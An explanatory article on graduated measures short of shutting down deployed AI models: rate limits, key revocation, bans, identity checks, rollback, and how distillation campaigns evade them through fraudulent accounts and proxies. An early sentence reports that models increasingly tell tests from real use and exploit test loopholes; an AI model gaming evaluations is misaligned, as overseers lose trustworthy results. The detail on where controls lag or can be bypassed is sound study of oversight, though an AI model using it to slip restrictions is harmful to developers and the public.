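# Graduated alternatives to full shutdown of deployed AI models

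## How a deployed model is served, and where it can be restricted

Graduated alternatives to full shutdown are measures that limit a deployed AI model while leaving it running. A developer can slow the model, shut out some users, block some kinds of request, remove the model's tools, or replace it with an earlier version. Governments can order some of these steps. Full shutdown stops the model running for all users, whether or not the developer keeps the model file.

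Developers test models before release, but the tests miss some dangers, which are discovered only once the public has the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. The idea of a graded response comes largely from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper defines a "deployment correction" as any action by which a developer restricts a deployed model, from limits on single users up to shutdown.

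### Weights, APIs, clouds and products

A trained model is a very large file of learned numbers, called weights. To run the model, a company loads the file onto specialised chips, which process incoming text and produce a response one fragment at a time. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can do the same. Developers of the strongest commercial models mostly keep the weights on machines that they or their partners control, and sell access to the model.

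Some customers use the developer's own app. Others write software that sends requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's programs call another's. Each request carries an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer and that the developer can cancel. With a key, a firm can build its own product on the model, as Slack and Khan Academy have done. People who use such a product may have no account with the developer, which makes them hard for the developer to identify.

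O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that most large AI deployments run in data centres owned by cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure. A cloud provider may just rent out the machines, or it may also sell the model to its own customers. If it sells the model, both the provider and the developer may be able to cut a customer off. The developer's rules can still apply when customers use the model through a cloud provider. For example, AWS's documentation includes a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, made through Amazon's cloud, that was refused under Anthropic's usage policy.

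### One request, from the app to the answer

Suppose a customer types a question into a booking assistant that a travel company has built on another firm's model. The order of steps described here is simplified, because providers arrange them differently and run some at the same time.

The travel company can be the first to restrict the assistant, either by removing the feature from its app or by barring one abusive customer. The developer would struggle to bar that one customer because all the app's traffic arrives under the travel company's API key.

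When the request reaches the developer's servers, software looks up the key. Anthropic's *Errors* documentation lists one error code for a faulty key and another for a valid key that lacks permission for what the customer requested. An operator can therefore cancel a key, or leave it working but remove its permission to use a particular model. Access rules can also treat whole classes of customer differently. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and offered the same capabilities, under the name Claude Mythos 5.2, only to organisations that had passed one of its verification programmes.

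A rate limiter then compares the account's recent use with a cap and rejects requests that exceed it. Anthropic also limits how quickly usage can increase, so in rare cases an organisation whose traffic jumps may have requests rejected. The operator can lower these limits for one account or for all accounts.

The request next goes through an input filter, usually a safety classifier, which is a smaller automated system that scores the request and blocks it if it appears dangerous. The operator can change which subjects the classifier covers, how strict it is, and what happens after a block. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes safeguards that the company sets separately for each model and subject. Depending on the subject, a flagged request either ends in a refusal or can go to a less capable fallback model. Microsoft lets customers adjust the strictness of its filters, but only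 approved customers may switch them off.

The operator has to decide in advance what happens when a filter fails. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if the filtering system is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, and the response includes an error message saying so. This keeps customers' products running during a fault, but it also means the model can keep answering without the restriction.

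Before the user's text reaches the model, the server or the app puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of it. An operator can rewrite this prompt without retraining the model, but the change affects only the products that use that prompt. Anthropic periodically updates the prompt in its own web, desktop and mobile apps, and its *System prompts* notes that these updates do not apply to the API. The travel company's assistant runs on the travel company's instructions, so an edit to Anthropic's prompt would not affect it.

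At the model level, the operator can restore an earlier version by changing which file of weights is used for a given model name. It can also shorten the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, though this breaks any product whose prompts exceed the new limit. It can also withdraw fine-tuned versions, which are copies of the model that customers have trained further.

Many models can use tools to search the web, run code or query a database. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model outputs a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. Anthropic's servers run some tools, including web search and code execution, and the company can switch these off for everyone. Customers' own machines run the rest, such as shell commands, file editing and, in the example, the travel company's booking system. Anthropic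 cannot switch off the booking system and can only stop serving the requests that lead to it. The party that runs a tool can also restrict it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, lists limited network access and human approval before code runs among the ways to do so.

An output filter checks the model's answer. For agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, Microsoft offers checks at four points: the user's input, each call to a tool, each result from a tool, and the final output. The checks on tools were still in preview, and customers have to configure them. Many services stream an answer to the user as the model produces it, so a filter can block an answer after part of it has already been sent. Anthropic tells customers to discard the partial text when this happens.

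### The five categories of 2023

O'Brien and colleagues sorted the available measures into five groups, drawing heavily on an earlier list by Shevlane and colleagues. The right-hand column below shows where each group fits in the request path.

| Category | Measures in the paper | Where they act |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking named users or groups; serving only an approved list | Account check |
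| Access frequency limits | Caps on prompts, on calls to outside software, on the number of users, on the number of applications | Rate limiter; sign-up |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Shorter context windows, session resets, no fine-tuning, output filtering, training a capability away, limits on autonomy | Model; output filter |
| Use-case restrictions | Bans on high-stakes applications, narrower versions of the model, limits on tools | Contract; choice of model; tools |
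| Shutdown | Removal from the market, cutting the power, decommissioning, a moratorium on redeployment | The whole path |

The authors meant developers to combine these options. For example, an outside auditor might keep the right to fine-tune a model while everybody else loses it. They wanted so many options because a developer with nothing milder than shutdown may hesitate to act. Shutdown breaks customers' products, sends business to competitors, and in some industries could cause deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone depended on either yet.

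The grouping counts limits on a model's autonomy as a feature restriction and limits on its tools as a use-case restriction, although an operator would often impose both for the same reason. The Frontier Model Forum later grouped measures more by how they work. It puts classifiers and the responses they trigger under detection and intervention, and user verification, staged release, tool permissions and sandboxing (running the model in a sealed-off environment) under access control.

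Rollback and deletion of the weights fit the 2023 scheme badly and need separate treatment. Rollback replaces the running version with an earlier one. It appears in the paper mainly as a fallback for customers during an incident, but it changes the model for everybody while the service stays up, so it is neither a restriction on some users nor a shutdown. Deletion is classed under shutdown, as part of decommissioning. But a developer can stop a model completely and keep the weights, then restart it if the alarm proves false. Deleting the weights removes that option without stopping the model any sooner.

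### Four stages and a worked scenario

The paper also adapts a procedure from a cybersecurity incident-handling guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for responding, decides who may act, and agrees on backups with critical customers, whose failure would endanger people. During monitoring, it watches requests and answers, retests the deployed model, follows user reports and the news, and sorts real incidents from false alarms. In execution, it alerts the authorities, judges the severity, contains the harm (by disabling an account, for example) and then works on the cause, while critical customers switch to their backups. In follow-up, it decides whether to restore service, tests the repair, notifies and possibly refunds customers, and investigates why nobody caught the problem earlier.

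To illustrate the stages with a hypothetical case, suppose Company A, after a long safe period, raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. The old cap stopped automated agents a few minutes into each hour. Without it, they become practical, and start-ups sell them widely. Journalists then discover that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. Separately, unknown people are using a network of agents to steal American chip designs. The security team follows its written plan for such events and reimposes the old cap on everyone except a pre-arranged list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy firms. It notifies the other customers and contacts any critical ones missing from the list to discuss substitutes. Several months later, once the culprits have been identified and further restrictions are in place,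 the company lifts the cap.

The cap suits this case because volume made the misuse possible and the company can impose a cap without knowing who is responsible. Milder measures work less well in two other scenarios in the paper. In one, attackers keep defeating a model's filters. The company considers serving only approved customers but rejects the idea because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. In the other, an automatic rule cuts off all but a few essential users once 3% of answers draw complaints. Because the fault lies in the model, the essential users still get irrelevant answers to about 15% of their requests, and the team shuts the model down.

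Practice has moved towards this scheme, though unevenly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chipmaker NVIDIA's safety framework, which provides for reduced access when the company detects misuse, and for rollback or discontinuation if the risk is significant. But *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, still found existing approaches to incident response a poor fit for the most advanced AI. It called for tested playbooks on when to freeze fine-tuning, revoke API access or roll a model back.

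### Public weights

These restrictions depend on the operator controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues excluded models with public weights from their framework because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable. The account check, rate limiter and filters are separate programs on the operator's servers, so anyone running a downloaded copy can leave them out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says these models come with "no undo button", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk after release as irreversible. Safeguards trained into the weights are part of the download, but the *Singapore Consensus* describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove.

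If a model's weights are stolen, the developer largely loses control of the model, just as if the weights had been published. A partner that legitimately holds the weights can also weaken the developer's control, unless its contract requires it to carry out the developer's restrictions. Some restriction is still possible after publication, because running a large model for many users takes a lot of hardware, which most people rent. A cloud provider could detect a harmful deployment of a public model on its machines and end it, though this would not affect copies on private hardware.

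### Enforcement, speed and authority

Measures often differ in whether the operator can enforce them technically, how soon they take effect, and who can order them. Cancelling an API key is easy to enforce because the server then rejects any request that uses it. A ban on high-stakes uses exists only in the contract until somebody finds out what customers are doing with the model, and O'Brien and colleagues note that such a ban requires checks on who the customers are.

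How quickly a restriction takes effect depends on where it is applied. A change at the account check affects the next request but may miss one that is already running, and some requests take more than ten minutes. When an agent uses tools that run on the customer's machines, each step sends a new request through the account check, so cancelling the key stops the agent at its next step. When the tools run on the developer's servers, several searches or code runs can take place within a single request, and the operator would have to interrupt the request itself. Training a dangerous capability out of a model is far slower, since the developer must also test that the repair worked and broke nothing else.

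The travel company, the cloud provider and the developer can each act on the part of the path they run. Within the developer, somebody must have permission to act at once. O'Brien and colleagues did not prescribe who, but they pointed to Toyota's production line, where any worker can stop the line by pulling a cord. In their scenario with the faulty model, the security team finishes its analysis by 5 a.m., while the chief executive is asleep, and the team's leader orders the shutdown under the written plan. Governments' powers to intervene vary by jurisdiction, and they generally need the developer or the host to carry out their orders.

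## Limiting how much and how fast a model can be used

Developers already use rate limits to divide computing power among their customers, and can tighten them during an incident without changing the model. They also cap spending, weekly use and the number of jobs in progress, and each cap restricts a different kind of heavy use.

### Rates, spending, allowances and queues

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A rate limit usually caps tokens as well as requests. Anthropic's *Rate limits* allows customers on the lowest standard tier 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute with its Fable 5 models. The token limits for the same customers are four times as high with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic may set lower limits for new organisations until they have built up a history, which it describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

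OpenAI also restricts how quickly a customer's traffic can grow. Its *Rate limits* advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. If traffic grows faster, the servers may reject requests even when the customer is within its other limits. At that pace a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half, which gives staff some time to notice it.

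Spending caps limit use over a longer period. Anthropic's standard tiers cap spending at $500, $1,000 and $200,000 a month, and a customer who reaches the cap is cut off until the next month unless Anthropic agrees to raise it. OpenAI's highest standard tier also allows $200,000 a month, and an organisation qualifies for it automatically once it has bought $500 of credit in total. A patient abuser can therefore qualify for a very high cap for little money.

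People who pay a flat subscription get a usage allowance instead. According to Anthropic's *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage*, the allowance resets every five hours, and the company reserves the right to add weekly or monthly caps. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the five-hour cap for verified subscribers to its $200-a-month Ultra plan but left their weekly allowance unchanged (EconoTimes, *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*, 2026). *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026) adds that Fable models have a separate weekly cap and that Anthropic verifies accounts to prevent fraud and abuse. A weekly allowance alone does little to limit use in the first hours of an incident, because a subscriber can use much of it in one sitting.

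A concurrency limit caps how many jobs an account can run at the same time. Anthropic applies a similar limit to batches, which are large sets of requests that customers submit for later processing. An organisation can have up to 200,000 to 500,000 batch requests in the queue, depending on its tier, and each request counts until the model has processed it. OpenAI instead limits the number of input tokens in the queue.

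### The token-bucket algorithm

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a token bucket. The "tokens" here are permits to send something, not fragments of text. According to Morph, a software vendor, each account has a bucket with a fixed capacity that refills with permits at a constant rate, each request removes some, and the server rejects requests when the bucket is empty.

Suppose the bucket holds at most *B* permits, *r* new ones arrive each minute, and each request uses one. An account that starts with a full bucket can spend the *B* permits already there, plus at most the *rT* permits that arrive during the next *T* minutes. The most it can send is therefore

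*B* + *rT*.

With a burst allowance of *B* = 100 and a refill rate of *r* = 10 a minute, one account can send at most 100 + 10 × 60 = 700 requests in an hour. If the operator cuts *r* to 1, the maximum falls to 160. The table also shows the effects of cutting the burst allowance and of one person controlling 500 accounts.

| Limit on each account | One account, first minute | One account, one hour | 500 accounts, one hour |
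|---|---|---|---|
| *B* = 100, *r* = 10 | 110 | 700 | 350,000 |
| *B* = 100, *r* = 1 | 101 | 160 | 80,000 |
| *B* = 10, *r* = 1 | 11 | 70 | 35,000 |

Cutting the refill rate by 90% makes almost no difference in the first minute, because the account still has its burst allowance. An operator who needs an immediate effect also has to cut *B* and remove the permits that accounts have saved.

The number of accounts matters more than either setting. With *N* accounts the maximum is *N*(*B* + *rT*), so somebody with 500 accounts can send 80,000 requests an hour under the reduced refill rate, over a hundred times what one account could send before the cut. To hold all 500 to a combined 700 requests an hour, the operator would have to limit each account to fewer than two, which would make the service useless to honest customers. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the operator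 can tie accounts to distinct people. Each new account also has its own burst allowance, so an abuser who keeps replacing accounts can send more requests than the refill rate alone would allow.

Real limits are much looser than those in the example. According to Morph, the bucket holds one minute's allowance, so an account limited to 100,000 output tokens a minute could receive up to 6.1 million in an hour, or about 12,000 answers of 500 tokens each. Anthropic may enforce limits over shorter intervals, for example by treating 60 requests a minute as one a second, which reduces the burst but barely changes the hourly total. Businesses need this much capacity, so a limit meant to contain misuse would have to be far below the normal one.

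Limiting one account can affect many people who share it. OpenAI sets its limits for organisations and projects, so lowering a travel company's limit would slow every traveller who uses its booking assistant. OpenAI advises such companies to cap each user's daily, weekly or monthly usage, and to consider manual review for anyone who exceeds the cap.

### Evidence from mass copying

The best public evidence on how people get around volume limits comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can also use distillation to copy a model without permission, which takes a very large number of answers.

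Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The exchanges came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account over the entire campaigns. One account in the worked example could send that many in an hour. Usage probably varied widely between accounts, but the average shows how few exchanges each account needs to send when a campaign uses thousands of them.

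*28.8 Million Claude Queries*, from the newsletter exitfundweekly, relays Anthropic's figures for another suspected campaign, in which nearly 25,000 fake accounts produced 28.8 million interactions in 45 days. Each account averaged about 26 interactions a day, which an ordinary user could easily match, so a limit low enough to stop those accounts would also stop many honest customers. Campaigns have since grown larger. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports 151 million exchanges in one that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

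Copiers also spread their requests across companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes Chinese companies sending requests through developers' own APIs, cloud providers and resellers, with software that switched to another route when one was blocked. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. A developer's rate limiter counts only traffic the developer can attribute to an account, so the three American security agencies advised companies to compare activity across providers. The agencies also recommended watching for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed.

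If the operator can link the accounts, it can apply one cap to the whole group, which restores some of the limit's effect. Anthropic found that accounts it traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic thought the accounts were balancing the load to get more requests through and avoid detection, but the coordination also helped to link them.

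Anthropic later had more success by reducing what copiers could get from each answer. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company credited safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the working that the model produces before its final answer. This reasoning is valuable for training other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first seen in July 2026, to extract the same kind of material from its models. Because Anthropic credits its reduction to restricting access to reasoning, the 90 to 99% figure doesn't measure what rate limits achieve. The published account figures show how copiers evade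 rate limits, but not how much abuse the limits deter.

### Harms that grow with volume

Throttling works best when each additional answer adds a similar amount of harm. Spam is the simplest case, because an account that can send 160 messages an hour does less damage than one that can send 700. In automated intrusion, more requests also let an attacker probe more targets, although a single successful break-in may be serious. O'Brien and colleagues suggested frequency limits to slow the production of misinformation, but for dangerous biological or chemical designs they preferred to filter the model's outputs.

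One correct answer about a biological weapon could be enough to cause great harm, and any limit that leaves the model useful will let one answer through. Throttling does help somewhat if the user needs many attempts to get past the model's safeguards. Suppose that each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

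If *p* is 1%, cutting the hourly maximum from 700 attempts to 160 lowers the chance of success within the hour from 99.9% to about 80%. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance falls from about 50% to 15%. But the attacker can continue after the hour ends, and with *B* = 100 and *r* = 1, the same 700 attempts take ten hours instead of one. The delay achieves little unless staff use those hours to find the account or repair the filter.

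### Long-running agents

The number of prompts a user sends is a poor measure of how much work an agent does, because one prompt can start hours of work. Running time, tool calls and the number of copies running in parallel are better measures.

Suppose a user starts 50 agents with one prompt each, and every agent makes one tool call a minute for eight hours. Together they make 24,000 calls. A limit on the user's prompts has no effect, because the burst allowance of 100 prompts covers all 50 at once.

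If the tools run on the customer's machines, the limiter counts each step as a request. With *B* = 100 and *r* = 10, the account can send at most 4,900 requests in eight hours, about a fifth of what the agents would need. If the tools run on the developer's servers, a limit on requests misses some of the tool calls. O'Brien and colleagues propose, among other measures, a cap on the calls a model can make to outside software in a given time, which would limit these calls directly.

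Limiting how quickly a customer can start agents does not cap how many run at once. The average number running equals the rate at which they start multiplied by their average duration. Anthropic's service for hosted agents accepts 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and related items. If a customer used every request to start a two-hour session, 36,000 sessions would be running at once, unless another limit applied. A concurrency limit caps that number however long the tasks last. Limiting the user in the earlier example to five agents at a time would cut the 24,000 tool calls to 2,400.

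Token limits come closer to measuring an agent's work than prompt counts do, but they can also understate it. Anthropic's input limits generally exclude cached input, which is text that its servers have recently stored and can reuse. With a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute and 80% of the input cached, a customer can process 10 million a minute. Agents tend to benefit from this because they resend much of the same history at every step. Subscription allowances take more into account. According to 林, the complexity of the task, the choice of model and the length of the conversation all affect how quickly a Claude subscriber uses up the allowance.

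Spending caps cover long tasks as well, but they may take effect late. OpenAI warns that enforcement of the hard limits customers set for themselves "is not instantaneous" and that a small amount of extra usage can get through. One customer reported a much larger overrun in a post on OpenAI's forum, *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account*. The customer had left an automated agent running and blamed the debt on a delay in the billing system. This is a single unconfirmed complaint, but an agent keeps sending requests during such a delay, when a person might stop.

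### Telling a safety limit from a capacity limit

Most usage limits exist to ration computing power. Anthropic says its API limits are meant to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity", and OpenAI says its limits are meant to prevent abuse, keep access fair and manage the load on its servers. The same limit serves all of these purposes, so customers whose limit has fallen usually cannot tell why. The error message shows which limit they have reached, but not why the developer set it at that level.

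Limits often change for other reasons, as Anthropic's did in 2026. Verdent (2026), a software vendor, reported that Anthropic had been quietly cutting some subscribers' allowances by up to half at busy times, and that it ended the practice on 6 May. The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its coding agent, Claude Code. Weekly limits then rose by 50% for about two months under Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). Anthropic also announced higher limits together with a deal for more computing power from SpaceX.

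A regulator or customer who sees only a new limit cannot know whether the developer acted on a danger or ran short of chips. This ambiguity lets a developer slow a model during an investigation without alerting the people it is investigating, but it also makes the developer hard to hold to account. Developers can make other restrictions just as hard to see. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed course in June 2026 after criticism for "quietly downgrading" certain requests to Fable 5.

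A commercial change can also remove a safeguard that nobody had recorded as one, as when Company A raised its hourly cap in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario. A developer could guard against this by recording which kinds of misuse each limit hinders and, before raising a limit, testing what agents can do at the higher level.

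## Restricting who can use a model

A throttled account can still send requests. To stop it completely, the operator has to remove its access. The operator can do this for one key, one account, a class of users, or everyone outside an approved list.

### From one key to an approved list

Revoking an API key disables a single credential. This works when a key is stolen, because the customer can create a new one and carry on. A customer who is misusing the model can also create a new key, so stopping them requires an account ban. A ban cancels all the account's keys and logins and forbids the holder to open another account. Like a rate limit, a ban on a company's account also affects everyone who uses its product.

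Suspending a class of users cuts off everyone who shares some attribute, such as a country, a subscription plan or an account less than a week old. The operator can do this without working out who is responsible for the harm, but it must be able to tell who has the attribute. In June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals from two models, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

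An approved list shuts out everyone the developer has not yet vetted, including honest newcomers, whereas open access lets abusers use the model until the developer identifies them. Vetting takes time, so an operator that wants to switch to an approved list during an incident needs to prepare the list beforehand.

### How a revoked key stops working

Revocation starts when the operator or the customer marks the key as invalid in a central record. Checking that record every time would slow each request, so the servers that receive requests often rely on a local copy of recent permissions, called a cache, which they refresh at intervals. Until a server refreshes its cache, it keeps accepting the revoked key. NHIMG, which publishes on the security of software credentials, considers this delay especially dangerous when the key belongs to an AI system or other automated software that can retry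 rapidly. Requests that are already running may also finish.

Let *R* be the refresh interval and *J* the longest time a job can run. In the worst case, a customer starts the longest possible job just before the last server refreshes, so the model keeps working for that customer for

*R* + *J*

after the revocation. With a refresh interval of 60 seconds and a ten-minute agent task, the delay is 11 minutes. Halving the refresh interval would save only 30 seconds, whereas ending the running jobs could save almost ten minutes. To end them, the operator needs a separate command that finds every job started with the key. When an agent's tools run on the customer's machines, *J* is only the length of one model request.

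Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured how long Google's servers accepted deleted keys, including keys for its Gemini models. In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for between nearly 8 and nearly 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Even at a 5% success rate, software sending five requests a second would get one through every four seconds on average.

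Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working about a minute after deletion, and its service-account keys, another type of credential, stopped after about five seconds. Even at Google's scale, then, credentials can be revoked much faster than the older keys were. Google at first declined to change anything, then reopened Leon's report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Leon tested only new requests. A ten-minute job that began at the end of the longest delay would finish about 33 minutes after the customer deleted the key.

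NHIMG recommends credentials that expire quickly, so that a slow revocation matters less. If each credential lasts five minutes, a server with an outdated cache can accept a revoked one for at most five more minutes, provided the system that issues new credentials has already recorded the revocation. But Leon cites an earlier finding that someone holding a deleted AWS key could create new credentials during the four-second delay before the deletion took effect. An operator responding to a stolen key should therefore look for credentials the thief created with it.

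### Account bans and replacement accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *Transparency Hub* (Anthropic, 2026). Earlier editions reported 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024 (February 2025 edition), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (August 2025 edition) and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition). Some of the increase may come from a change in what the company counts. In 2025 it described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy, and in 2026 it added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions.

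The totals don't show how many bans concerned dangerous misuse. An Anthropic study of cyberattacks covered 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 (summarised in Goargula AI News, 2026). About two-thirds had used AI to write malware, and 6.5% had used it to move through networks they had already broken into. The share of users Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

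Some bans are mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number appealed. In the second half of 2024, users filed 36,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,500 bans, or about 4%. The higher rate could mean that more bans were wrong, or that Anthropic reviewed appeals more generously. Overturned bans were less than 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026, but the error rate could be much higher because most banned users never appealed.

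Banning an account achieves little if the abuser has another one ready. The fraudulent accounts behind the mass copying of Claude often came from commercial proxy services, which resell access to models. Anthropic found one service running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it. Copiers also used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, according to ClawBeat. Stolen keys make the response harder because banning the account would punish the victim of the theft.

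There is little public evidence on how long developers take to detect these networks. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. The campaign produced over 13 million exchanges in total, but Anthropic did not say how many came before detection. Detection did not end the campaign immediately. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

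The larger campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba lasted from May to July 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, it peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of up to about 860 per account, over thirty times the average in the 45-day campaign described earlier. Accounts this busy should be easier to spot, yet the campaign went on for weeks. The dates don't show when Anthropic first noticed it or how long any one account stayed open.

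These figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the policy debate. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggested that Anthropic may have published its February findings to help build a case against selling more chips to Chinese companies, according to TechInformed. Anthropic did argue in the same announcement that the campaigns strengthened the case for export controls. It also said that industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which supports some of its attributions.

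### What identity checks establish

Identity checks make a banned account more expensive to replace. Suppose an abuser keeps *N* accounts open, each costs *c* to set up, and each lasts *L* days before the developer bans it. Replacing them costs

*Nc* / *L*

a day. With 20,000 accounts at $2 each, lasting ten days, the abuser pays $4,000 a day. If verification raises the cost of an account to $20, the bill rises to $40,000, and if the developer also finds each account within two days, it reaches $200,000. These prices are hypothetical, but they show why verification and fast detection work best together.

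Each kind of check establishes something different about the customer:

| Check | What it establishes | Cost to honest users | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Somebody can pay with this card or account | Links use of the model to financial records; excludes people without an accepted card | Stolen or borrowed cards |
| Government document, often with a photo of the face | A person matching the document took part in the check | A verification company handles sensitive data; excludes people without accepted documents | Forged documents; paying a real person to take the check |
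| Organisation records | A legal entity exists and the applicant has some tie to it | Discloses the customer's business; disadvantages freelancers and informal groups | A shell company that hides the real customer |
| Internet address | Where the connection appears to come from | Reveals an approximate location; can block travellers | A proxy server in a permitted country |

OpenAI announced in 2025 that organisations would have to verify their identity before using its latest models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected developers to show photo identification from a permitted country and prove that they belonged to the organisation. It also expected OpenAI to tie each developer to a single organisation, which would stop one person from verifying one organisation after another.

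Anthropic has introduced identity checks for some Claude users. Users whose check fails because of a blurry photo or an expired document can try again, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. Anthropic can still ban an account after its user passes, for example if it finds that the user is underage or opened the account from an unsupported country.

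Checking users at sign-up does little to establish who uses the account afterwards. In IT Brew (2025), the analyst Litan argued that account verification "is just not enough", because criminals hijack verified users' credentials, and recommended also watching for unusual behaviour. Requiring a physical security key at login makes theft harder, but the rightful holder can still submit other people's requests.

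Resellers do this as a business. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes suppliers of phone numbers for sign-up checks, brokers who create false identities, and people who provide their biometric data, such as face scans. Other dealers resell unused allowances. The developer may verify a real person for every account without knowing anything about the people whose requests reach the model.

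People sometimes use a model without knowing it. In September 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of secretly passing their own customers' prompts to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts and presenting the answers as their own. Some of the prompts contained sensitive military and government data, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Checking the account holders' documents would not have identified the customers who wrote the prompts.

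Stricter checks may have done little to reduce unauthorised access overall. James, a journalist at Tom's Hardware, reports research suggesting that each new Anthropic control has created a market for bypassing it. Proxy networks were selling access to Claude for 90% less than the official price. If verification had made accounts expensive to replace, sellers who relied on replacing them would struggle to offer such a discount. The price is weak evidence, though, because the networks had another source of income from harvesting their users' data.

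Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes, the routes fraudsters most often used to gain access. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to copying, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*.

### Bans by country and ownership

OpenAI blocked its services in China in mid-2024. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access there either, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to organisations under Chinese ownership or control, even when they operate elsewhere. Anthropic argued that such companies would find it hard to resist demands from the authorities wherever they were based. It also feared that subsidiaries could use Claude to build military or intelligence applications, or copy it to improve their parent companies' models.

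A location rule needs only an internet address or a billing country, so an operator can apply it to all traffic within minutes. An ownership rule requires the developer to find out who controls each customer, which can mean tracing several layers of companies in different countries. A shell company with a local director and bank account may pass every check in the table. The ownership rule still gives the developer grounds to ban a customer after learning who owns it, and it deters large companies that would not risk being caught.

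These rules also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. A Chinese-owned manufacturer in Europe may want Claude only to answer customer emails, but the ownership rule excludes it just as it would a military contractor. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that employees may reach a model through internal tools or autonomous agents, which makes excluding individuals even harder.

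### Trusted access in 2026

Developers also use identity checks to give some customers access to more capabilities than the public gets. This has gone furthest in cybersecurity, where the same capability helps defenders repair a flaw and attackers exploit it, so blocking that capability for everyone would leave defenders without it.

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026)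 reported that the new total was about 200 and that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations.

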